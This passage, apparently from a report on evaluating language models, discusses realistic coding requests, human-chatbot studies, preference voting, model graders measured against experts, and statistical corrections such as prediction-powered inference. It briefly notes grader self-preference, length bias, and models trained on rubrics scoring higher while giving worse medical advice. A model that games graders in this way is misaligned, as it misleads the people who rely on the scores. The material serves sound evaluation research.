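Kim and colleagues drew the 718 requests from more than 6,000 sessions, keeping only the first request in each and removing anything that wasn't a coding task the agent could act on. The comparison therefore leaves out follow-up messages and general conversation. Real requests differed from the usual benchmarks less in length than in content, perhaps because developers often paste in error messages. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the benchmarks.

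### What happens when the request says less

To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues took 381 SWE-bench problems, removed information until the mix of information matched that in real requests, and had a model rewrite them in a casual style. The code and the tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times.

| Model | Solved, original request | Solved, realistic request | Rank before and after |
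|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 1, 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 2, 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 3, 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 4, 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 5, 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 6, 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 7, 7 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Casual wording had no consistent effect, and the drop came mostly from leaving out the expected behaviour. When Kim and colleagues removed it from bug reports, four models' average solve rate fell by 8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points combined. Yet just 5% of real requests included the expected behaviour or, for a new feature, the reason for wanting it.

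Some of the drop may come from the grading. If a developer writes "it crashes on empty input, fix it", one good programmer might make the program return an empty result and another might make it show an error message. The tests were written for the fix that the project originally adopted, so only one of these might pass. Removing the expected behaviour from the request makes the question more open-ended, but the tests stay the same. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the failed fixes a developer would have been happy with.

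The study also didn't allow clarifying questions, which a good assistant might ask. It left out the strongest models available at the time, which may be better at guessing what the developer wanted.

Patwardhan and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction when they tested GPT-5 on versions of the GDPval tasks with less context. The model did worse when it had to work out what the job required. A benchmark score therefore measures how a model performs when it is well briefed, and most users will get somewhat worse results.

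The change in ranking is less convincing. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but its lead over Qwen3.7 Plus was half a point, less than either model's scores varied between runs. Kim and colleagues call the shift between these two models statistically significant and put it at 3.7 points, although their published solve rates imply only 1.5. First place and the bottom three didn't change.

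### What happens when a person has to ask

In the tests described so far, researchers wrote every request. Bean and colleagues had participants act out scenarios such as the student's headache, and also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models the participants used. The models usually named a relevant condition on their own, but the people using them usually did not, and they did no better than a comparison group who looked for help however they normally would.

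A high score on the written scenarios was therefore a poor guide to whether the chatbot would help a patient. The models had the medical knowledge, but the participants didn't get it from them, partly because their opening messages often left out information the chatbot needed. The participants weren't ill, though, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be less able to.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using questions from MMLU, whose gold labels leave little room for dispute. The researchers chose 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and removed those with errors. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with one of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer and could put the question to the chatbot however they liked.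 The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times on its own.

When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people used them, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if people had tried the question themselves first. The gap seems to have narrowed partly because people left out parts of the question or worded them ambiguously, which reduced the benefit of the stronger model. People also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, which seems to have helped Llama more because it made more mistakes.

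The better model still came out ahead, but a company might not pay much more for 5 points. Both models are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details, which a test of complete questions can't measure.

The results for individual questions differed even more. Chang and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on each question with the accuracy of people using it, and found a correlation of about 0.45. If talking to a person made no difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. A developer therefore can't learn much about which questions will give users trouble by looking at the ones the model gets wrong on its own.

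Some of the mismatch is easy to remove. Many leaderboards make a model reply with only the letter of an option. Scores from that method differed by an average of 21 points from the scores of people using the model. Letting the model write a normal reply and having another model extract the answer cut the difference to 10 points, without human participants.

### What public votes add

In preference voting, users choose the queries. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor types whatever they like, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. This doesn't require an answer key, a rubric or an expert, so people can vote on a travel plan or a poem as easily as on a factual answer.

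The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, as in *JudgmentBench*. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b:

probability that A wins = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of votes against B. If B is twice as strong as a third model, C, then A is six times as strong as C and should win about 86% of votes against it, even if nobody has compared the two. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair.

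Votes are comparative judgements by people who may know little about the subject, so they are good evidence about tone and helpfulness but weak evidence about anything the voter can't check. The student with the headache can judge which reply is clearer, but he probably can't tell which is medically right, and he might prefer calm advice to rest over advice to go to hospital.

The main evidence in favor of closed tests is the 0.96 correlation between MixEval's rankings and Chatbot Arena's. We would expect a high correlation if larger and better-trained models improve at most things together. Someone choosing between a leading model and one from two years ago can almost certainly use a closed test to identify the better one.

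### How much a correlation can tell you

A correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, so it stays the same if every model's score is halved or drops by 10 points. In the coding results above, the seven models' original and realistic scores have a correlation of 0.98, yet every model lost between 4 and 8 points. The original benchmark is a good guide to which model solves more problems, but it overstates how many each will solve.

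The correlation also depends on which models are compared. MiniMax M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored well below the others on both versions, which raises the correlation. Among the four models that scored between 48% and 51% on the original problems, it is only about 0.5. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but buyers usually choose between models with scores about this close.

Even 0.96 leaves room for error. If r is the correlation and s is the standard deviation of the models' open-ended scores (roughly, how far a typical model is from the average), then predictions from closed scores will typically miss by:

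typical miss = s × √(1 − r²)

If s is 10 points and r is 0.96, the prediction is typically off by 2.8 points. Two models with identical closed scores typically differ by more than that in open-ended quality, about 4 points, because both predictions can be wrong. If r is 0.90, they typically differ by about 6 points.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of query, because neither a closed test's total nor a model's strength on Chatbot Arena is broken down by kind. Suppose 2% of voters' messages describe medical symptoms, and model A wins only 20% of votes on those messages but 55% on everything else. Its overall share is 0.98 × 55 + 0.02 × 20 = 54.3%, so it still ranks above its rival. Winning 55% on symptoms too would have raised that share by less than a point. Any two overall rankings can therefore correlate very highly even if a model is severely weak on rare queries.

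To find the weakness, an evaluator has to count the votes on symptom messages separately. By the formula from the section on costs, a margin of error of 10 points takes 97 votes. Because only 2% of messages are about symptoms, getting those 97 means collecting about 4,850 votes between the two models. A popular website could collect that many, but the result would still show only which reply people liked. Doctors would need to judge whether the advice was safe, and they could grade 97 symptom messages directly without anyone collecting the other votes.

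A correlation also describes only the models in the sample. If a developer trains a new model to do well on closed questions, its score can rise without any improvement in the advice it gives, much as training on rubrics raised the scores of some models' medical answers while making the answers worse. The new model would then fall far from the old trend, and the closed test alone would not show this.

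## Can a model grader stand in for an expert?

Doctors could grade the 97 symptom messages in the last example, but few evaluators could pay them to do it again for every kind of query and every new model. Evaluators usually use a model grader instead and check it against experts on a sample of answers. The experts and the grader mark the same answers, the grader without seeing the experts' marks, and the evaluator measures how closely the two sets of marks agree.

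Experts also disagree with one another, so evaluators compare the grader's rate of agreement with experts to the rate between two experts. A grader that agrees with doctors on 70% of answers is a poor substitute if doctors agree with one another on 95%, but about as good as another doctor if they agree on 70%.

### Nearly as good as a second expert

OpenAI built GDPval's automated grader from GPT-5 and trained it to compare pieces of work as professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

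The gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% under GDPval's half-credit rule. The idealised case from the section on expert agreement gives a rough idea of its size. If an expert is right with probability p, the grader is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. The grader agrees with them 65.7% of the time, which implies that it is right about 74% of the time. It makes about 26 mistakes per 100 comparisons, while one expert makes about 18 and a panel of three experts makes about 8.

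The grader's agreement with experts also varied by model. It was lower for OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own output. Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, on weak models, because the human's work was easier to recognise as better. Developers usually want to grade their newest and strongest model, so the average probably overstates how well the grader would do that job. The figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, such as those that need internet access or software in languages other than Python.

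In medicine, the best-known comparison comes from Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, a collection of medical benchmarks. They used a jury of three models, which scored answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and averaged the scores. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, as in the study of the three psychiatrists. In the version they used:

intraclass correlation = (B − E) / B

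B measures how much the answers' average scores differ, and E measures how much the raters disagree about particular answers. The result is 1 if the raters agree perfectly about how the answers differ, and 0 if the averages differ no more than disagreement alone would produce. Agreement was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Even at 0.47, rater disagreement accounts for about half of the differences between the answers' average scores.

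| Compared with clinicians' scores | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.474 | 0.305 | 0.625 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning to a reference text) | 0.441 | 0.250 | 0.668 |
| ROUGE-L (overlap of wording with a reference text) | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| Other clinicians | 0.426 | 0.458 | 0.520 |

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version, describes the jury as matching the agreement between clinicians, but the table supports this only weakly. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.474 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did worse than clinicians on notes and better on answers to patients. BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians overall, even though it cannot tell whether a treatment is safe, so a higher score is not enough to justify replacing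 clinicians.

Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them. This makes sense for ranking answers, but a jury that marked every answer a point too high could still get a perfect result.

### A plain rubric beats more elaborate prompts

Evaluators can try to improve a model grader by changing its instructions. In April 2026, Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five ways of doing this on four sets of answers that experts had already scored: school essays, replies to harmful requests, and two sets on specialised biology.

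In the simplest method, the grader scores one answer using the experts' rubric. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The third checks one required item at a time and adds up the results. The fourth breaks the rubric into weighted parts. In the fifth, a program searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on artificial examples.

The table shows the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. Lower is better.

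| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology, first set | Biology, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| One item at a time | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted parts | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
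| Non-experts | 0.159 | not tested | 0.187 | not tested |

The plain prompt had the smallest error on three sets and was within 0.003 of the smallest on the fourth. Dev and colleagues suspect the tuned prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely and the extra detail in rewritten rubrics added noise. Checking one item at a time did help some smaller models. On the first biology set, it cut the error of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155.

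Dev and colleagues also estimate that the grader used less than a thousandth of the time and money that people did. The people were a small pilot group of non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 answers in the first biology set. After allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays. It was 1.5 points lower on biology, a difference that could easily be chance.

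Replacing experts would probably save even more, since their fees are higher. But the finding that the grader was at least as accurate applies only to the comparison with non-experts. The study used the experts' scores as the correct answers, so it shows how closely the grader matched them but not whether a second expert would have matched them more closely. The study is good evidence for replacing non-expert graders, and Dev and colleagues advise developers to check a grader against experts in the field before using it.

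### Graders built from experts' standards

Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI put more expert work into the grader. In October 2026, they described graders that assess how chatbots report the news. Senior experts explained their reasoning about real model replies in long interviews, and staff turned this into written standards with examples. Two other experts applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Forum AI then adjusted the graders until they reproduced the settled labels, and tested them on about 150 citations and 160 replies that it had set aside.

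They report the grader's results as F1, which combines precision (the share of the grader's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Grader against settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
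| Whether the reply is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a reply leans politically | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The columns use different scales, so the grader's higher numbers on three of the four don't mean it beats the experts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't. About 60% of the test replies failed the neutrality test. If the grader labelled 86% of replies correctly, its agreement after correcting for chance would be about 0.70, close to the experts' 0.72. That is still a good result, although settled labels are easier to match than a single expert's.

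The grader was much worse at judging how well sourced a whole reply was than at ranking individual sources. Its average source score for each reply had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts', compared with 0.76 for individual sources. Someone could use it to find bad citations but should be careful about using it to rank whole replies.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build graders without the experts' standards. These graders did far worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for whole replies. The comparison favours Forum AI's grader, because the agents saw no expert labels, had one round of revision and invented their own scales. The result is still consistent with RubricBench, where models judged answers much better with human rubrics than with their own, and with RAND's plain prompt, which used the experts' rubric unchanged. Expert input to the instructions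 seems to matter more than how elaborate they are.

Forum AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it builds such graders and its test categories include tasks for particular customers. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't easily repeat the results. Its grader for factual accuracy, probably the most important quality in news, is at an earlier stage and has no published results yet.

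### Cheap, consistent and often different from the clinicians

The most detailed test of model graders against local experts, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), comes from Rwanda. It used 524 questions of the kind community health workers ask when they need advice about a patient. Five models and local clinicians answered each question. Six Rwandan general practitioners, in two groups of three, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including harm, missing information and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors in each group scored every answer separately, and the third led a discussion when their scores differed by more than a point.

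Five model graders scored the same answers. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. The best grader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, passed on four of the 11 criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight and OpenAI's GPT-5 too harsh on eight. A weighted jury passed on five, but Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A jury with equal weights passed on one.

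A grader can pass this test without being able to tell good answers from bad ones, because random scores with the right average would also pass. To measure agreement on individual answers, Williams and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. It averaged 0.22 between models and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between models. The discussions probably raised the clinicians' figure. The higher agreement between models than between models and clinicians suggests that the models share scoring tendencies that the clinicians don't. If so, adding more models to a jury won't remove those tendencies.

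The graders were also very consistent, with an average kappa of 0.90 when the same model graded the same answers again. The most expensive grader cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. But a consistent grader repeats its mistakes, and grading the answers again would not have revealed them without the clinicians' scores. On the criterion for bias against groups of patients, nearly every model gave nearly every answer full marks, while the clinicians saw problems in some.

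HealthBench had reported a much better result, with GPT-4.1 matching doctors on all 34 shared criteria. Williams and colleagues think the rubric's form explains part of the difference. HealthBench's yes-or-no marks leave less room for harshness or leniency than scores from 1 to 5. MedHELM used a five-point scale, but its rescaling removed differences in harshness before the comparison.

How much a grader's harshness matters depends on what the scores are used for. If GPT-5 scores every answer one point lower than experts would, the ranking of the models stays the same, but a hospital that requires an average of 4 might reject a chatbot that its own doctors would accept.

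The clinicians' scores also have limits, since all six clinicians worked at one district hospital and none had more than five years' experience. The model graders had only a simple prompt, and adding Rwandan clinical guidelines to it might have helped.

### Length, order and style

Model graders' scores also depend on features that have little to do with quality. Williams and colleagues measured how the odds of a higher score changed when an answer was one standard deviation longer, a typical difference in length. The last column shows the resulting probability for an answer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of the higher score.

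| Grader | Change in odds for a longer answer | Even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | × 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | × 1.20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | × 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.38 | 77% |

Longer answers may contain more useful information, so the clinicians' 1.20 is a fairer baseline than 1. Claude's and Gemini's figures were far higher, although the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-5's was not, so this bias isn't inevitable, but GPT-5 was also one of the graders furthest from the clinicians' average scores.

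When a model grader compares two answers, their order can decide the result. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six openly available models as graders on German hospital documents. They gave the graders each pair of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders. The graders reversed their verdict on 17% to 34% of pairs.

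Grading each pair of answers in both orders and counting reversed verdicts as ties removes most of the position bias, but doubles the cost. The remaining verdicts can still be wrong, because a grader that strongly favors a certain style will choose the same answer in both orders.

Style is harder to study. Pakull and colleagues found that when the human's summary moved from first to second place, graders switched from the human's summary to the model's far more often than the reverse. They interpret this as a preference for machine-written text. But the graders who switched to the model's summary chose whichever summary came first both times, so a preference for the first position would produce the same result.

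In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 scored replies based on GPT-4 higher than clinicians' drafts, but so did models from Google and Meta. This suggests that these older models, at least, are biased toward machine-written replies in general, though the replies may also have been better.

People also favour answers from their own group. In the Rwandan study, answers by clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score from other clinicians, a stronger effect than any reported preference of a model for its own family. The clinicians may have valued local knowledge that the models lacked, or recognised a familiar way of writing. When a model grader disagrees with them, it may be because the clinicians are biased.

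Together, these problems can change decisions. Pakull and colleagues found that replacing the expert panel with a model grader changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons and missed 10.2% of clinical errors. On summaries of medical reports, the graders' overall chance-corrected agreement with experts was between 0.62 and 0.87, but every grader was off by more than a point on average when judging whether a summary was succinct.

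The graders in the German study did worst when comparing two texts. In *JudgmentBench*, however, that was the lawyers' strongest format, and GPT-5.4 also did better at comparing drafts than at applying rubrics. A result for one format may not hold for another.

Some tasks suit model graders much better. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model and physicians sorted a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories. The model agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

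### When the answer is already written down

Model graders do best when they have a correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade another model's answers to hard mathematics problems. Its agreement with a rule-based check, corrected for chance, was 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A model about 400 times smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 with the reference, well above DeepSeek-V3's score without it.

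Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern on science and general knowledge questions. People compared answers with the reference, using web searches and calculators where necessary, and recent models did this about as reliably as a second person. Models grading without the reference mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, which accounted for over 80% of the strongest models' mistakes.

Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write shorter replies when they have no options to work through.

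The method doesn't work for summaries or translations, which can have many good answers. Even for short answers, Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving several answers at once or being vague.

A rubric helps a model grader in a similar way when a criterion states the exact fact to look for, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller.

### From checked queries to unchecked ones

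If a model grader agreed with experts on a sample of answers, its marks on other answers will be about as good as an expert's, provided those answers resemble the sample. Evaluators who replace experts with a grader usually rely on this agreement. But they often don't know whether the other answers resemble the sample, because they use the grader to mark answers that no expert has seen.

In MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues used a jury of models to grade open-ended answers on 13 benchmarks but compared it with clinicians on only two. The jury did better than the clinicians on one and worse on the other. The average of the two is a poor guide to the other 11, which include different kinds of medical writing.

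The samples can also be easier than real use. Williams and colleagues removed 18 question-and-answer pairs on which the clinicians couldn't agree, and Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a unique answer. Both choices make sense for a study, because researchers can't check a grader against a label that doesn't exist. But users still ask questions like the ones removed, and the grader will score those answers too.

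Language can also affect how closely a model grader matches experts. When Williams and colleagues switched from English to Kinyarwanda, GPT-5 graded more harshly and MedGemma, Google's medical model, graded more leniently, so both were further from the clinicians' grades. An evaluator who had checked these graders only in English would have missed the change.

Small samples also miss rare failures. If a grader approves a dangerous reply once in every 100 answers, a random sample of 56 answers, the number in MedHELM's comparison, would contain no such case 57% of the time (0.99⁵⁶ = 0.57). The grader could do well on the sample and still approve about 100 dangerous replies in 10,000 answers.

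Passing a test is better evidence of ability for a doctor than for a model grader. An exam covers a small part of medicine, and doctors who pass it treat patients whose cases no examiner has seen, but we have long experience of what such doctors can do, and other doctors often notice their mistakes. Model graders can also fail where a person with similar knowledge probably wouldn't, as when GPT-4.1 treated a study from 2026 as fictional because of its date. And if one grader marks every answer, its mistakes all push the results in the same direction, while those of several independent doctors might partly cancel out.

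The case for replacing experts with a model grader is therefore strongest for narrow tasks where evaluators keep checking the grader's work. A hospital could use a model grader for the four-category sorting task and have doctors re-mark a random sample of recent answers every month, including ones the grader approved. At the Rwandan rate of $9.17 per answer, re-marking 200 answers would cost about $1,800. The hospital would need a new sample if it began to serve patients in another language or switched to a new chatbot, because statistical methods can correct an average score only for mistakes on the kinds of query that the sample contains.

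## How far can a few expert labels be stretched?

A hospital that has doctors re-mark 200 of its chatbot's replies each month can also use those marks to correct the model grader's average score. Without a correction, it has to choose between the doctors' average and the model's. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a small set of expert labels gives an imprecise average, while a large set of model grades gives a biased one.

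The size of the bias depends on how good the chatbot is. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good replies and fails 80% of bad ones. It will pass 55% of the replies from a chatbot that is right half the time, and 83% from one that is right 90% of the time, so it measures a true gap of 40 points as 28. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that only a perfect grader gives an unbiased pass rate for every chatbot.

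### Correcting the average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sets of marks. Suppose a model grader passes 76% of 10,000 replies. Doctors and the grader also mark a separate random sample of 200 replies, of which the grader passes 77% and the doctors pass 70%. The grader was 7 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 76 − 7 = 69%. In general:

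estimate = average of f over N replies + average of (Y − f) over n replies

Here f is the model grader's mark (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y is the expert's mark. N is the number of replies that only the model grader marked, and n is the number that both marked. The estimate's variance is:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

Var(f) measures how much the grader's marks vary between replies, and Var(Y − f) measures how much its errors vary. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true average. Adding more model grades shrinks only the Var(f) term.

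Suppose 70% of replies deserve a pass and the grader agrees with experts on 85% of all replies. If its errors are balanced, it wrongly passes 7.5% and wrongly fails another 7.5%. Marks with a 70% pass rate have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The difference between the expert's mark and the grader's, Y − f, is 1 or −1 on 15% of replies and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.15.

| Method | Variance | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
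|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 0.21/200 = 0.00105 | 3.2 points | 200 |
| PPI with 10,000 model grades | 0.21/10,000 + 0.15/200 = 0.00077 | 2.8 points | 272 |
| PPI with the best weighting | 0.00062 | 2.5 points | 336 |

Plain PPI can be less precise than the expert labels alone. In this example, that happens if the grader agrees with experts on less than about 79% of replies. A later version, PPI++, avoids the problem by taking a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the experts' own average. The best weight for the PPI estimate is:

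λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

The covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures how much the experts' marks and the grader's marks vary together. Here, 62.5% of replies are passed by both the experts and the grader, compared with the 49% expected if their marks were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.135, which makes λ 0.63.

Whether this saves money depends on prices. In the Rwandan study, a clinician's label cost $9.17 and a model's grade cost $0.12. At those prices, 10,000 model grades cost $1,200. If the hospital spent that on about 131 more clinician labels instead, it would have 331, almost exactly the effective number it got from the model grades with the best weighting.

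Fewer model grades would be a better buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of replies experts should mark to get the most precision from a fixed budget with plain PPI:

share = √( (model's price / expert's price) × E / (V − E) )

E is the average squared difference between the two marks (0.15 in the example), and V is the variance of the experts' marks (0.21). Experts should label about 18% of the replies, so the hospital should add about 900 model-graded replies to the 200, not 10,000. This costs about $1,970 and is as precise as 261 expert labels, whereas spending the same money only on expert labels would buy 214. If E is nearly as large as V, the model grades aren't worth buying.

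### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any correction of this kind could save. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts', they proved that unlimited model grades can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example ρ is 0.64, so 200 expert labels can never be worth more than 341, however many replies the model grades.

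Their main result is that this factor can't exceed two when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. More exactly, the limit holds when the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer. The proof also assumes that marks are pass or fail, that the evaluator randomly picks which replies the experts mark, and that the method is unbiased. Comparing the grader's agreement rate to the model's pass rate makes the most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

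The limit matters most for strong models because they rarely fail. If a model fails on 10% of replies and its grader is wrong on 15%, many of the replies the grader marks as failures are good. The table shows what 200 expert labels are worth, assuming unlimited model grades, the best weighting and balanced errors.

| Grader's agreement with experts | Model passes 70% | Model passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
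| 85% | 341 | 206 |
| 90% | 477 | 249 |
| 95% | 893 | 418 |
| 98% | 2,151 | 953 |

A grader can agree with experts at a high rate and still be almost useless. If experts pass 90% of a model's replies, a grader that passes every reply agrees with them 90% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, where one model's answers replaced the answer key, and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test where GPT-4's choices replaced those of experts. The effective number of labels grew by a factor of less than two, except when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

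If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to four. A grader is most likely to be this accurate when grading is easier than answering, as when it has a reference answer. Grades that express a probability instead of a pass or fail also helped, but on MMLU the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

For open-ended professional work, the savings may be much smaller. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that models win half of their comparisons, the correlation between its grades and the experts' is about 0.31, so unlimited automated grades would help only as much as about 11% more expert labels. Even unlimited free grades from a second expert, who would agree 71% of the time, would help only as much as about 21% more labels, because experts' choices are so noisy.

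PPI++ also needs expert labels for each model being compared, so comparing five models with 200 labels each takes 1,000. One way to reduce that number is to measure the grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for the others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, both graders were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 than when they came from Gemma 3. In the worst case, reusing the error rates gave a confident result that favoured the less accurate model.

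### Choosing what experts see

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to replies picked at random, so evaluators might do better by choosing which replies to send to experts. The simplest way is to divide queries by kind and send experts more replies from the kinds that the grader handles badly. Suppose half of the queries are simple questions and half are requests for advice, and the grader in the example agrees with experts on 97% of replies to simple questions and 73% of replies to requests for advice. The best split of the 200 expert labels is then 50 for simple questions and 150 for requests for advice. With plain PPI, this split makes the 200 labels worth about 338, compared with 272 when replies are picked at random.

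The evaluator has to correct the results for each kind of query separately and weight them by that kind's share of all queries. If each reply has its own chance of going to an expert, the evaluator can instead divide each reply's correction by that chance. A reply with a 10% chance then counts as ten replies.

A wrong guess about where the grader fails can make the estimate less precise. If the evaluator sends experts 150 simple questions and 50 requests for advice, the 200 labels give only as much precision as about 148 would without the model grader, so the hospital would have done better not using it. This can also happen with real data. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), choosing people for a post-election survey by a model's uncertainty gave a less precise result than choosing them at random. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a more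 adaptive method on eight datasets, where it sometimes beat plain PPI and random sampling and sometimes did worse.

Evaluators can also send experts the answers on which several model graders disagree, but this misses mistakes the graders share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel of models with only a few effective votes, so experts should also check some answers on which all the graders agree.

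A grader may be uncertain because it doesn't know what experts would say or because the experts disagree with one another. More labels can fix only the first problem, so the grader's total uncertainty is hard to use when choosing which answers to send to experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separated the two sources on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 ordinary annotators. The task was to predict how the annotators' answers were distributed. When Lail sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels, choosing those where the grader seemed not to know how annotators would answer removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty.

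But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, removing 14.3 units of error compared with 15.0. The grader's stated confidence didn't help, since it averaged over 90 out of 100 and didn't track the grader's mistakes.

### Adaptive pairing

When ranking models, evaluators can choose which two to compare next. They can skip a model that is clearly the worst, since more votes on it won't help identify the best. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined this adaptive pairing with a version of PPI in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They ranked ten models using 10,000 simulated votes per trial and judgments from a panel of ten model graders on another 30,000 prompts.

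| Method | Trials that correctly certified the best model |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, votes only | 38% |
| Adaptive pairs, votes only | 52% |
| Adaptive pairs, votes and model grades | 74% |

In a related test, adding the model grades reduced the average squared error of the models' scores by 36%, about as much as collecting 1.55 times as many votes would have. The votes came from another model that stood in for people, so the gain with real experts could be different.

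Sargent and colleagues also used the extra precision to compare expensive models less often. This cut the cost of running the models by 53% with an ideal grader, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one. These savings don't include human labour.

Adaptive pairing needs the same correction for unequal chances of selection. Without it, standard PPI++ produced 90% confidence intervals that almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models. Sargent and colleagues therefore always chose some pairs at random. They also proved that if the chance of showing people a particular pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision unless the grader predicts human votes perfectly.

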